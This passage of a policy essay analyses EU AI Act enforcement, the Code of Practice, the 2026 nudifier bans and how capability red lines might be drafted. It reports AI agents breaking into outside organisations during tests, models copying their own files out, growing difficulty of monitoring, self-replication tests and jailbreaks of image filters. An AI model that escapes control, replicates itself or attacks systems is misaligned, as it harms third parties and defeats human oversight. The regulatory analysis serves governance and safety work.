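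Risks to fundamental rights and democracy are not on the list of four, although signatories must consider them when they look for further systemic risks. The choice was controversial. While the experts were still drafting the Code, two of the Act's chief negotiators, Benifei and Artigas (2025), wrote *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They asked for a strong text that protected society from systemic risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, and told her to reject any Code that did not.

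For each of the four risks, a signatory must define tiers of capability that it can measure with tests. At least one tier must be beyond what the current model can do. The signatory then decides which results it will accept, explains why, and allows a safety margin. Companies write such thresholds very differently, but the procedure is the same for all signatories.

Suppose a company defines three tiers for biology. A model in the lowest tier explains what is in textbooks, one in the middle tier helps a trained biologist fix a failed step, and one in the top tier can guide a beginner through the whole process. The company decides to accept a top-tier model only if its filters stop 999 of every 1,000 dangerous requests. Its new model is in the top tier, but the filters stop only 990.

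The company must not continue developing, release or use the model until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. In the meantime, it has to withhold or restrict the model, or withdraw it if customers already have it. If the filters later block 999 of every 1,000 dangerous requests, the company can launch the model. With 100,000 dangerous requests a year, about 100 would still get through, compared with 1,000 under the weaker filters.

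The company could also revise its framework to accept 990. It would have to justify the change and send the new version to the AI Office, which might object, but the Code sets no numerical threshold that the change would breach.

Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model, and they normally have to bring in independent evaluators. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one that has already passed, or if they search and find nobody qualified. Who counts as qualified is still unsettled, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of an AI Office workshop on it. The Code also sets deadlines for incident reports, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own files out of the company's systems.

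### Signatories and refusers

More than two dozen companies were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. No Chinese developer was on it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Meta and Zhipu.ai had both signed the Seoul commitments a year earlier, and much of the Code's safety chapter contains the same commitments. One difference is that a regulator reads the documentation companies produce under the Code, which may have deterred some from signing.

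A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. It has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether they are adequate. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with those in the Code.

Until August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.

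But a company that has not signed the Code has not promised to stop. Article 55 requires it to mitigate risks but does not mention withholding a model, so the company could argue that it had mitigated a serious risk as far as possible and was free to release the model. The Commission would have to use its own powers to prevent the release.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission alone enforces these rules, through the AI Office. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can demand a provider's documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance, and the Scientific Panel can ask it to make such a demand. Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate the model and demand access to do so.

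*Article 93* gives the European Commission the strongest powers here. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can request mitigation. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model where "necessary and appropriate". The article does not explicitly require an evaluation before this second kind of request. The provider may avoid a request by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

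The European Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request, breaks its duties, gives misleading information or refuses access to a model. *Article 101* of the AI Act sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission must first hear the provider's side and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

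| | Breaking an Article 5 prohibition | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Usual maximum | €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| Company with a turnover of €10 billion | €700 million | €300 million |
| Start-up with a turnover of €10 million | €700,000 | €15 million |

The last row follows from the text, though it looks like a mistake. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* notes that the lower of the two Article 5 figures applies to small firms and start-ups. Article 101 has no matching relief. A young laboratory with large investments and hardly any sales could therefore face a much higher maximum fine for a dangerous model than for a prohibited practice. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate, so it would probably impose far less than the maximum.

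For the large companies that build most of these models, the order is reversed. The maximum fine for failing to control a model that helps cause a pandemic is three-sevenths of the maximum for illegal social scoring. The law firm VdA links the Act's high fines to the "self-regulatory nature of many obligations". By that reasoning, the model rules should carry the higher fines, because they leave more to the company's judgement than most of Article 5 does.

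A recall may matter more to a large developer than a fine. If a model brings in €2 billion a year from European customers, six months off the market would cost the developer €1 billion in revenue. But a recall has little effect on copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it first used them later that month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent questions to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. It sent questions about copyright to more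 than 30 companies.

In October, the Commission took up the cases of AI agents that had broken into outside organisations during tests that summer. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act even covers a model that escapes from a test.

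In November the Commission requested more information, asking how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. The Scientific Panel contributed questions to the requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

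On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The main legal obstacle is the research exemption. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, this puts them outside the Act's scope. Several lawyers doubt that the Commission can punish either company for what happened in a test. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

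The Commission has some good arguments for limiting the exemption. Article 55 expressly mentions risks that stem from a model's development, which would be strange if development were always exempt. The definition also excludes models only "before they are placed on the market", so testing a model that customers already use should not be exempt. And the Commission's FAQ treats a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product it sells. The exemption applies most clearly to a model that nobody outside the laboratory has used, and new capabilities first appear in such models.

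Virkkunen said in October that the EU's existing rules are adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). But if the Court of Justice eventually agrees with the lawyers, the rules will not cover agents that attack outsiders before release unless the EU amends the Act.

Some campaigners want the EU to start by using the law it has. In an open letter to the EU's heads of state and government in the European Council, The Future Society, CeSIA and the Swiss-based group Pour Demain urged full enforcement of the rules for advanced AI. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell also backed the call. Uuk summarises three demands. The Commission should follow up its requests for information with all its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The EU should be able to verify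 providers' claims independently, such as those about computing power and test results. It should also support Canada's proposed international Technology Stability Board for AI.

The first two of these groups run the *Global Call*, yet these demands concern enforcement and institutions rather than a new prohibition. The groups may be asking for what they can get soonest. The letter goes beyond the public evidence in one claim, that AI systems attacked European IT systems. In November, the Commission was still asking whether the incidents had affected the EU.

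Four months is too short to judge the regime. The Commission has asked detailed questions and refused incomplete answers, which is more than most regulators have done with AI developers. But nobody has yet seen it evaluate a model against a provider's wishes or order one off the market. It is therefore unclear whether the Commission could remove a model within days, as it might have to if the model could help start a pandemic.

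### Whether this is a conditional red line

The Code's rule against proceeding looks like a conditional red line, because it bars release unless the risk is acceptable. It is stronger than the Seoul version because a company that ignores it may also be breaking Article 55. However, breaching the Code is not itself an offence. The Commission would have to show that the company failed to assess or mitigate a systemic risk, and the broken commitment would be evidence.

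The Code lets each company decide what "acceptable" means. One company might accept filters that stop 990 of every 1,000 dangerous requests, while another insists on 999. Both can follow the Code, yet they may reach opposite decisions about equally capable models. A red line in the campaigners' sense would be the same for both. Competition also discourages caution, because the more cautious company loses customers to the other one.

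There is a reasonable argument for letting developers set their own criteria. They know their models better than officials do, and the tests change every few months, so a number that legislators fixed in 2024 would probably be out of date by now. The AI Office also sees every signatory's criteria, so it can notice if one company tolerates ten times as many failures as another and ask why. Rejecting the weaker criterion as inadequate under Article 55 would in effect set a minimum for everyone, though the Office has not publicly done this so far.

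The checks on compliance are weaker than the rule itself. The provider runs most of the tests, picks the outside evaluators and writes the report. The AI Office can demand more, but it has to know what to ask for, and for that it depends partly on outsiders. Companies that build products on someone else's model can report a suspected breach under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), and the Scientific Panel can raise an alert. The open letter's demand for independent verification addresses the right problem, since a threshold does little good if nobody outside the company can tell when a model crosses it.

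For now, this is closer to supervised self-regulation than to a red line. The Commission's power to restrict or recall a model could change that, because it would let the Commission decide case by case that a risk is unacceptable, even if the company never signed the Code.

### Other laws on malicious use

The AI Act says little about weapons and hacking partly because other laws already forbid them. The Elcano Royal Institute explains that legislators wanted to avoid banning the same conduct twice. Breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime throughout the EU, whether or not AI is used, and international conventions cover biological and chemical weapons.

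Criminal law mostly punishes people who meant to do harm. It works well against someone who directs an AI agent to attack a bank, but is much less useful when the agent chooses the target on its own, because there may be no person with the necessary intent. EU law also makes it a crime to intentionally supply hacking tools for use in such attacks, but this covers only tools made mainly for that purpose, which excludes general-purpose models.

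The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to make their products more secure. This gives attackers fewer flaws to exploit, though it does not make them less capable.

The EU's export controls add a little more. Its 2021 regulation on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, requires companies to get a licence to export listed goods, software and technology. They may also need one for an unlisted item if they know that the buyer wants it for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. These controls apply to exports from the EU, but most leading models come from the United States and China. The controls on listed software also generally exempt anything in the public domain, so they would do little to restrict an open model that anyone can download.

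## How the EU list of prohibitions can grow

If these other laws prove too weak, the EU could add a dangerous capability to the list in Article 5. It has extended the list once, in July 2026, but the AI Act's procedure for reviewing it played little part.

### The yearly review

*Article 112* of the AI Act, as reproduced by RGPD, requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses need to change, and to submit its findings to the European Parliament and the Council. The Commission can add high-risk uses itself by delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Any use it adds must fall within one of eight areas named in the Act and be at least as risky as those already listed.

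The Commission cannot amend Article 5 on its own. To add a ban, it has to propose an amendment, which Parliament and the Council must both adopt. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. There is a decent case for leaving bans to legislators, since a ban takes a product off the whole EU market and carries the Act's highest fines, but doing so means that nobody can add one quickly by the normal route.

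The first review was due in August 2025. The Commission missed that deadline, as Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, reported, and completed the review on 20 May 2026. The Act sets no test for adding a prohibition, so the European Commission inferred one from the purpose of Article 5. It sees a need for review only if at least two conditions both hold:

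- A new or emerging AI practice undermines EU values or the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and Article 5 does not cover it.
- Other EU legislation still leaves a gap.

The Commission also looks for "substantial evidence" that the practice is especially harmful and abusive.

### What the first review found

On 13 May 2025, the Commission asked member states whether the list of prohibitions should change. Most of those present saw no need, and nine confirmed this in writing. They said there was hardly any experience to learn from, because the bans had applied for only three months and the enforcement rules would not apply until August 2026. This is a good reason not to redraw the existing bans but a weaker reason not to add one, since authorities would learn nothing about AI and malware from even five years of enforcing the ban on social scoring.

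One member state suggested a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malicious software that could harm critical infrastructure, compromise databases or endanger fundamental rights. The Commission replied that existing EU legislation seemed to cover these risks sufficiently, and marked the subject for further monitoring. Its examples were the Cyber Solidarity Act, which organises how EU countries detect and respond to large cyberattacks, and the 2013 directive that makes hacking a crime. The directive applies only to people who intend a crime, and neither law lets an authority take an AI system off the market because of what the system can do.

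Even if adopted, the suggested ban would have covered only systems *intended* for malware, which excludes general-purpose models. It would probably also not have covered ARTEX, the security-testing tool that attackers reportedly used against the Commission five months after the review came out.

The Commission also held a public consultation in June and July 2025 and received 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organisations. Slightly more than 10% of the respondents, or roughly 60, proposed new bans. That share is a poor measure of how many people want more prohibitions, because the consultation was mainly about high-risk systems and the Commission counted everyone who skipped the question about Article 5 as satisfied with the list.

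The Commission looked for evidence of harm in an OECD database that uses software to collect reports of AI incidents, mostly from the news. The database listed 3,791 incidents between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. About 10% concerned products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices and self-driving cars. The Commission examined about 30% of the incidents in more detail, and roughly two-thirds of these, about 760, seemed relevant to Article 5.

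The only gap it found concerned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The existing bans on manipulation and exploitation do not apply to these systems, because the systems do not manipulate the victims into doing anything. A man who puts a colleague's holiday photo into a "nudifier" app can humiliate her even if she has never used or heard of the app.

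### What the method leaves out

Some of the 3,791 incidents had caused no harm by the time they were reported. The Commission classed these as hypothetical and excluded them, considering only damage that had occurred or was reasonably likely to occur because of the incident. This is sensible for most products, because many AI dangers reported in the news never cause harm. But if a laboratory test showed that a chatbot could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, the result would probably count as hypothetical until someone made the virus.

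The data were also a year old when the review appeared, a long time in this field. They end eleven months before AISI, the UK's testing institute, reported the first success by any model against even its small, weakly defended company network. A database of news stories also leaves out anything companies don't disclose. The AI Office should have better evidence for later reviews, because providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to it and it develops the method for the review.

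These limits come from the Commission, not the Act. The Commission wrote the conditions and chose the data, so next time it could decide, without anyone's permission, that a well-designed test is evidence of harm that is "reasonably likely to occur".

### A self-replication ban under the two conditions

Suppose a campaign group asks the Commission to ban the sale, supply and use of any AI system that copies itself to other computers without explicit human authorisation.

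Part of the first condition is easy to meet. Article 5 does not cover self-replication. A system that copies itself onto a hospital's servers interferes with the hospital's property and perhaps with its patients' privacy, both of which the Charter protects. If nobody could remove the system, it might eventually threaten lives as well.

The group would have more trouble showing that self-replication is an "emerging practice". It could cite AISI's RepliBench tests, METR's finding that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. But AISI and METR assessed what AI could do, which the Commission would probably class as hypothetical. The attack on Hugging Face was real, though the agents did not copy themselves. The proposal would most likely fail here under the method used in the first review.

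On the second condition, the Commission could say that other law already deals with the problem, citing the duties for the most capable models, which extend to self-replication, and the criminal law on hacking. The group would answer that those duties do not apply to smaller models, that a duty to mitigate is not a prohibition, and that criminal law is of little use when no person intended the break-in.

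The group's best argument, though, would be how the Commission treated sexual imagery. EU law already required member states to criminalise child sexual abuse material, and a 2024 directive requires them to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, but the Commission still found a gap. In the same review, it relied on a criminal law to conclude that malware was sufficiently covered. The Commission had some grounds for treating the two differently, since it had found a considerable number of incidents that existing bans did not clearly cover, and sexual deepfakes were prominent among them. But that concerns how much harm there has been, which belongs under the first condition. The second condition therefore seems flexible. If a self-replicating system did serious damage, the Commission would probably not treat other laws as a reason to reject a ban.

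### How the 2026 bans were added

The review did not lead to the new bans. The dates, most of them from Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, show that legislators had agreed on them before it came out:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI, without any new ban |
| January 2026 | The European Parliament says it will push for a ban on nudifiers |
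| 13 and 26 March 2026 | The Council, then Parliament, adopt positions that include a ban |
| 7 May 2026 | The two institutions reach a provisional agreement |
| 20 May 2026 | The Commission completes its review and reports the gap |
| 16 and 29 June 2026 | Parliament, then the Council, approve the law |
| 27 July 2026 | The law enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The new bans start to apply |

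A scandal in January drove these events. Users of the social network X were generating sexual images of real people with its chatbot, Grok. Eunews cites an estimate by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced 3 million sexually explicit images and 20,000 depicting child sexual abuse. In March the Commission confirmed in a letter to Lagodinsky, one of the Act's original negotiators, that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. Legislators therefore learned the review's main finding in time, even though the review itself was late.

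The Omnibus was already under consideration. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the Council and Parliament both added the bans, which the Commission had not proposed. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that people saw a gap in the law and saw the Omnibus as an opportunity to address it. Euronews reported that when the negotiators reached their deal, lawmakers called the ban a moral and legal "red line".

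The governments were less united at first. Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records their views on a Spanish proposal for such a ban, from February:

- **Finland** opposed adding prohibitions because they could delay the Omnibus. The duties for high-risk systems would start on 2 August unless the EU postponed them in time, and Finland wanted companies to know well in advance.
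- **Ireland** supported a ban on AI systems that enable such material, but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences.
- **Belgium** supported Spain's aim as long as it did not hold up the Omnibus.
- **Slovenia** also supported the aim, but warned against duplicating existing laws.

Finland's worry was reasonable, since the law entered into force only six days before the deadline. But the ban was probably not the main reason the law came so late. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by a European network of digital rights groups and eight other organisations, describes the rules on industrial machinery as the central dispute in the final negotiations.

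EDRi agrees that the harm is severe, but objects that legislators rushed the bans and bypassed Article 112, which offered a legitimate way to add prohibitions after proper consultation, especially with the people affected. It fears that any political majority could now use a fast bill to reopen the Act, including to remove protections. EDRi also finds the choice of bans selective, because the EU still allows emotion recognition in policing and migration and still lets European firms export systems that they cannot sell at home.

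EDRi's argument is partly wrong, or at least overstated. Article 112 requires the Commission to report but gives nobody the power to add a ban. A ban proposed after a review would have needed the same votes in Parliament and the Council as the Omnibus did. It would also have come much later, because the review was already seven months overdue when Parliament adopted its position. EDRi is more convincing about quality. A separate proposal would normally have come with an assessment of its effects, and groups such as sex workers and security researchers would have had more chance to point out problems in the draft. The fear about precedent is also justified, since the same law that banned nudifiers postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

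Supporters of a capability ban could try the same route the next time the Commission proposes to amend the Act, but they would probably find it harder. Legislators moved quickly on nudifiers because there were many identifiable victims and hardly anyone defended the product. An AI agent that attacks a software platform causes less outrage, and general-purpose models have many defenders.

### Who breaks the new bans

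The first of the two new bans, Article 5(1)(ba), covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The second, Article 5(1)(bb), covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic images that show no real child.

Many ordinary image generators could produce such material, so legislators had to decide when their providers are to blame. In the final text, the European Union sets two alternative tests. A provider breaks the law by placing a system on the market or putting it into service if:

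- generating the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose; or
- the system's design, training, capabilities or features make that material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so generating a prohibited image by accident is not a violation.

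An app advertised as a way to undress classmates fails the first test. The second test is aimed at products like Grok. Suppose a company launches a general photo editor that refuses to undress people. Users then find a prompt that gets past the refusal eight times out of ten, and post it on a forum. The result is now foreseeable, and reproducible without modifying the software. The company complies if it promptly blocks the prompt and its other safeguards are as good as the best available. Leaving the prompt working breaks the law, even if the company never wanted anyone to make such images and nobody has complained.

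In a recital, the EU explains that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material being generated. They can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and restricting who may use it. They must withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them.

EDRi warned that providers should not be liable simply because third parties can jailbreak or adapt a general-purpose system. The final wording mostly meets this concern, because a jailbreak that worked once for one expert would hardly be "reproducible". Liability seems fair when a provider ignores a well-known jailbreak. EDRi also fears that companies will protect themselves by blocking lawful sexual or medical content as well. This concern is harder to dismiss, because a company that filters too little risks a fine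 of up to 7% of its turnover, while filtering too much would only annoy some customers.

Open models are the hardest case. If someone downloads an open image model and retrains it on pornography, that is probably a "significant technical modification", so the original developer is not responsible. The person who then offers the result as a nudifier fails the first test. But removing a model's safeguards can take very little work, and the text does not settle whether that counts as a significant modification. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Targeted and Ignored* that the EU should fully enforce the ban and also cover misuse of open models, as well as "gateway" websites that steer visitors to nudifier apps.

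Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and concluded that about one in six women members were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. That figure includes search entries for content that may no longer exist or may never have existed. They found live manipulated images of eight members, all women, and found 22 members on gateway sites. They attribute most of the harm to small and often offshore sites, which a European authority will struggle to fine.

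It is too early to know how well the bans work, since they have applied for only a few days. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is still consulting on draft guidelines for them, until 8 January 2027. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that the Commission is also questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how the apps reach people through their platforms. That may achieve more than pursuing app makers one by one, because an offshore developer would lose many of its customers without access to the app stores.

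### A model for capability bans

The second provider test could be useful well beyond sexual imagery because it concerns what a system will do for anyone who asks. The provider is in breach as soon as it releases a system that lacks adequate safeguards and can reliably be made to produce the forbidden result. Under the ban on manipulation, by contrast, an authority must prove that the system distorted someone's decision and that this caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

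Legislators could use the same wording to ban other dangers. For example, a provider would break the law if substantial help with making a biological weapon was a foreseeable and reproducible outcome of its system and the system lacked adequate safeguards against it. Legislators could also add this as a second test to the suggested ban on malware, which would then cover general-purpose systems as well as tools built for crime. The table compares this kind of ban with two existing EU rules.

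| | Ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Ban using the safeguards test | Duties for the most capable models, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an authority must show | A manipulative technique that distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | A foreseeable, reproducible result and inadequate safeguards | Failure to carry out a duty, such as mitigating systemic risk |
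| What it applies to | AI systems of any size | AI systems of any size | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Usual maximum fine | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

Such a ban would restrict researchers and defenders less than a ban on the capability itself. A company could still train a model that finds software flaws and offer it to banks and hospitals, because limits on who may use a system count as a safeguard. The campaigners' red line on cyberattack is similar, since it forbids "uncontrolled release".

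It would not be a red line in the strict Beijing sense, because a dangerous system could stay on the market if its safeguards were good enough. Unlike the Seoul commitments, Article 5 would not leave the company to decide what is good enough, since an authority could overrule the company and a court could overrule both.

A rule copied word for word from the nudifier ban would be too lenient for the worst dangers, though probably about right for most cyberattacks. Under that ban, safeguards are acceptable if they "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of a bad result. If people made a million prohibited requests a year and the filters stopped all but one in 10,000, a hundred would get through. If these were requests for sexual images, up to a hundred people would suffer a serious wrong, and the provider could then close the loophole. But one successful request for help with a pandemic virus,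 in capable hands, could kill millions even if the provider closed the loophole afterwards.

The test fits self-replication less well because the nudifier ban concerns material a system produces rather than actions it takes. The wording could still cover self-replication. If a system copied itself without permission in half of a regulator's trials, that would be a reproducible outcome, and the provider would have to show that its safeguards prevented it outside the laboratory.

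### The second review

The next Article 112 review is due in 2026, and the European Commission had not published it by early December. In the first review, it promised to watch for emerging risks and to pay particular attention to the subjects it had marked for monitoring, which include malware. It also encouraged national authorities to consider whether Article 5 deals adequately with malicious applications that have "a high potential for misuse". Those authorities have been able to use the Act's investigative rules only since August, so they will not have much to report yet.

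The Commission knows far more than it did in May, because it has since demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that attacked outside organisations. Whether this information counts in the second review depends on the review's cut-off date. If that review again relies on incidents at least a year old, the Commission will not consider the attacks of July 2026 until the third.

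## Whether a capability red line can be written and checked

Even if the Commission came to accept laboratory tests as evidence, someone would still have to draft a capability ban and catch the developers who broke it. Most of Article 5 covers things people do with software, which investigators can look for in contracts, police records and chat logs. A capability ban would instead cover what a model could do, perhaps before it has ever done it, so an authority would usually have to test the model.

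### What the text has to fix

An enforceable ban needs a defined act, a threshold, a test, somebody to run the test and a consequence. For the campaign's line on systems that copy themselves, with invented details, it might look like this:

- Act: an AI system installs a working copy of itself on a computer outside its operator's control, and no human has approved that copy.
- Threshold: it succeeds at least once in 100 attempts.
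- Test: the system gets $500, 48 hours and a simulated internet, but no password to its own model files.
- Tester: a public institute runs the test before release, with the developer's safeguards switched off.
- Consequence: a system that reaches the threshold stays off the market, and a developer that skips the test pays a fine.

Changing one of these details can reverse the result. Shanghai researchers announced in 2024 that AI had crossed this line, but they had left the models' files on the computer, and the models would probably have failed the harder task above. Whether the safeguards are on matters just as much. A ban on the capability concerns what the system can do, so the institute would need to test it with the safeguards off. Testing with them on shows what the system will do for a member of the public.

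*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests narrowing a definition by marking out clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then working through the cases in between. It is clearly acceptable for an agent to back up a folder on request, even if the folder contains the agent's own files, and clearly unacceptable for it to rent a server under a false name and install itself there. A harder case is an agent that starts fifty copies of itself on its operator's computers to finish a job sooner. The draft above permits this because the operator still controls the computers. Some people would want a stricter rule, but they could see which words to change.

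"Power-seeking" is much harder to define. The Beijing scientists wanted to stop AI from unduly increasing its own power and influence. The essay's more testable version covers any action that leaves the system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". A company might ask an agent to organise a conference, and the agent might open a payment account, obtain the password to the mailing list and ask for a bigger budget. Each step makes the agent more capable of achieving goals in future, and a competent human organiser would take the same steps.

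The essay's other suggestion, a list of special cases, seems more promising. The law could forbid an agent to collect passwords that its task doesn't require, switch off its own logs or hide money from its operator. But the listed acts would then fully define what is banned, so the drafters might as well leave out the word "power".

Lee (2026), in *PRISM Risk Signal Framework*, objects that nobody can list every dangerous output in advance, and instead proposes red lines on how a model ranks values. One proposed line is crossed if "power" enters a model's top five of ten values. In about 397,000 forced choices collected from seven models, power ranked ninth or tenth for every model. Lee accepts that the link between these rankings and what models do in free conversation still needs validation. Until somebody establishes that link, a court is unlikely to take a product off the market because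 of how it ranks values in a test.

### Where three developers put their thresholds

The leading developers have already written thresholds for their own use. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes a threat from start to finish without people | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training. Higher: replaces the scarce specialists needed for a new weapon |
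| Cyberattack | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No separate threshold |
| Automated AI research | Critical: for several months, produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at up to five times the cost, or doubles the pace of progress |
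| Escaping human control | A subject for research, with no threshold yet | Enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out serious loss of control | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |

All three worry about weapons and about AI that speeds up AI research, but they have little in common on loss of control. The essay describes self-replication as relatively easy to define, but OpenAI still treats it as a research topic because the company's account of the danger isn't developed enough to support measurement.

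The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI measures help for novices against the tools available in 2021, Google against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for new weapons, against the best models of 2023. The same model could therefore be far more helpful than the tools of 2021 but hardly more helpful than a rival's model from last year.

When Google decides whether the remaining risk of releasing a model is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can already do. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, Google's own release probably adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but it makes a poor red line because once the least careful company crosses the threshold, every other company has a reason to follow.

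According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. A rewrite in February 2026 separated what Anthropic will do by itself from a stricter list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now says it cannot commit to the stricter list unilaterally, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace if it paused alone. It does promise to follow that list if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following it too.

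### What happened when a model reached "Critical"

OpenAI's framework had its first real test at the highest level this summer. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, and said it would bring in government agencies and outside testers. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra was the company's first model to meet the threshold and described the stronger safeguards being prepared for release. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is now available to the public.

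The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so "Critical" does not mark a point beyond which nobody should go. The threshold worked as OpenAI had designed it and clearly changed how the company handled the model, but OpenAI still went from "cannot rule out" to preparing a release in less than four weeks.

OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting its April 2025 framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). There may be good reasons to revise it after the events of this summer, but a legislator who wanted to put the industry's own thresholds into law would have to decide which version to use.

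Law can also influence which risks companies list. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The document covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, neither of which is among the three risks that OpenAI's own separate framework tracks most closely.

### Thresholds that everyone could share

A shared threshold could start from the amount of harm. Jackson and colleagues cite California's Senate Bill 53, which requires developers to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people would meet California's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's.

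Setting a red line at a number of deaths doesn't help anyone judge whether a particular model is likely to cause them. Phrases such as "meaningful uplift" don't help either. Jackson and colleagues consider such phrases too vague to enforce consistently, and compare two ways of connecting a model's abilities to expected harm.

One method estimates the damage a model could add by breaking an attack into steps. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, each attack has five steps, and each step works half the time. About 31 attacks succeed (1,000 × 0.5⁵). If a new model raises the chance of success at each step to 60%, about 78 succeed (1,000 × 0.6⁵). At €2 million per successful attack, expected annual damage rises from roughly €62 million to €156 million, about two and a half times as much. A test of any single step would show only a modest improvement and would not reveal this increase.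 Regulators could then limit how much expected damage a model may add.

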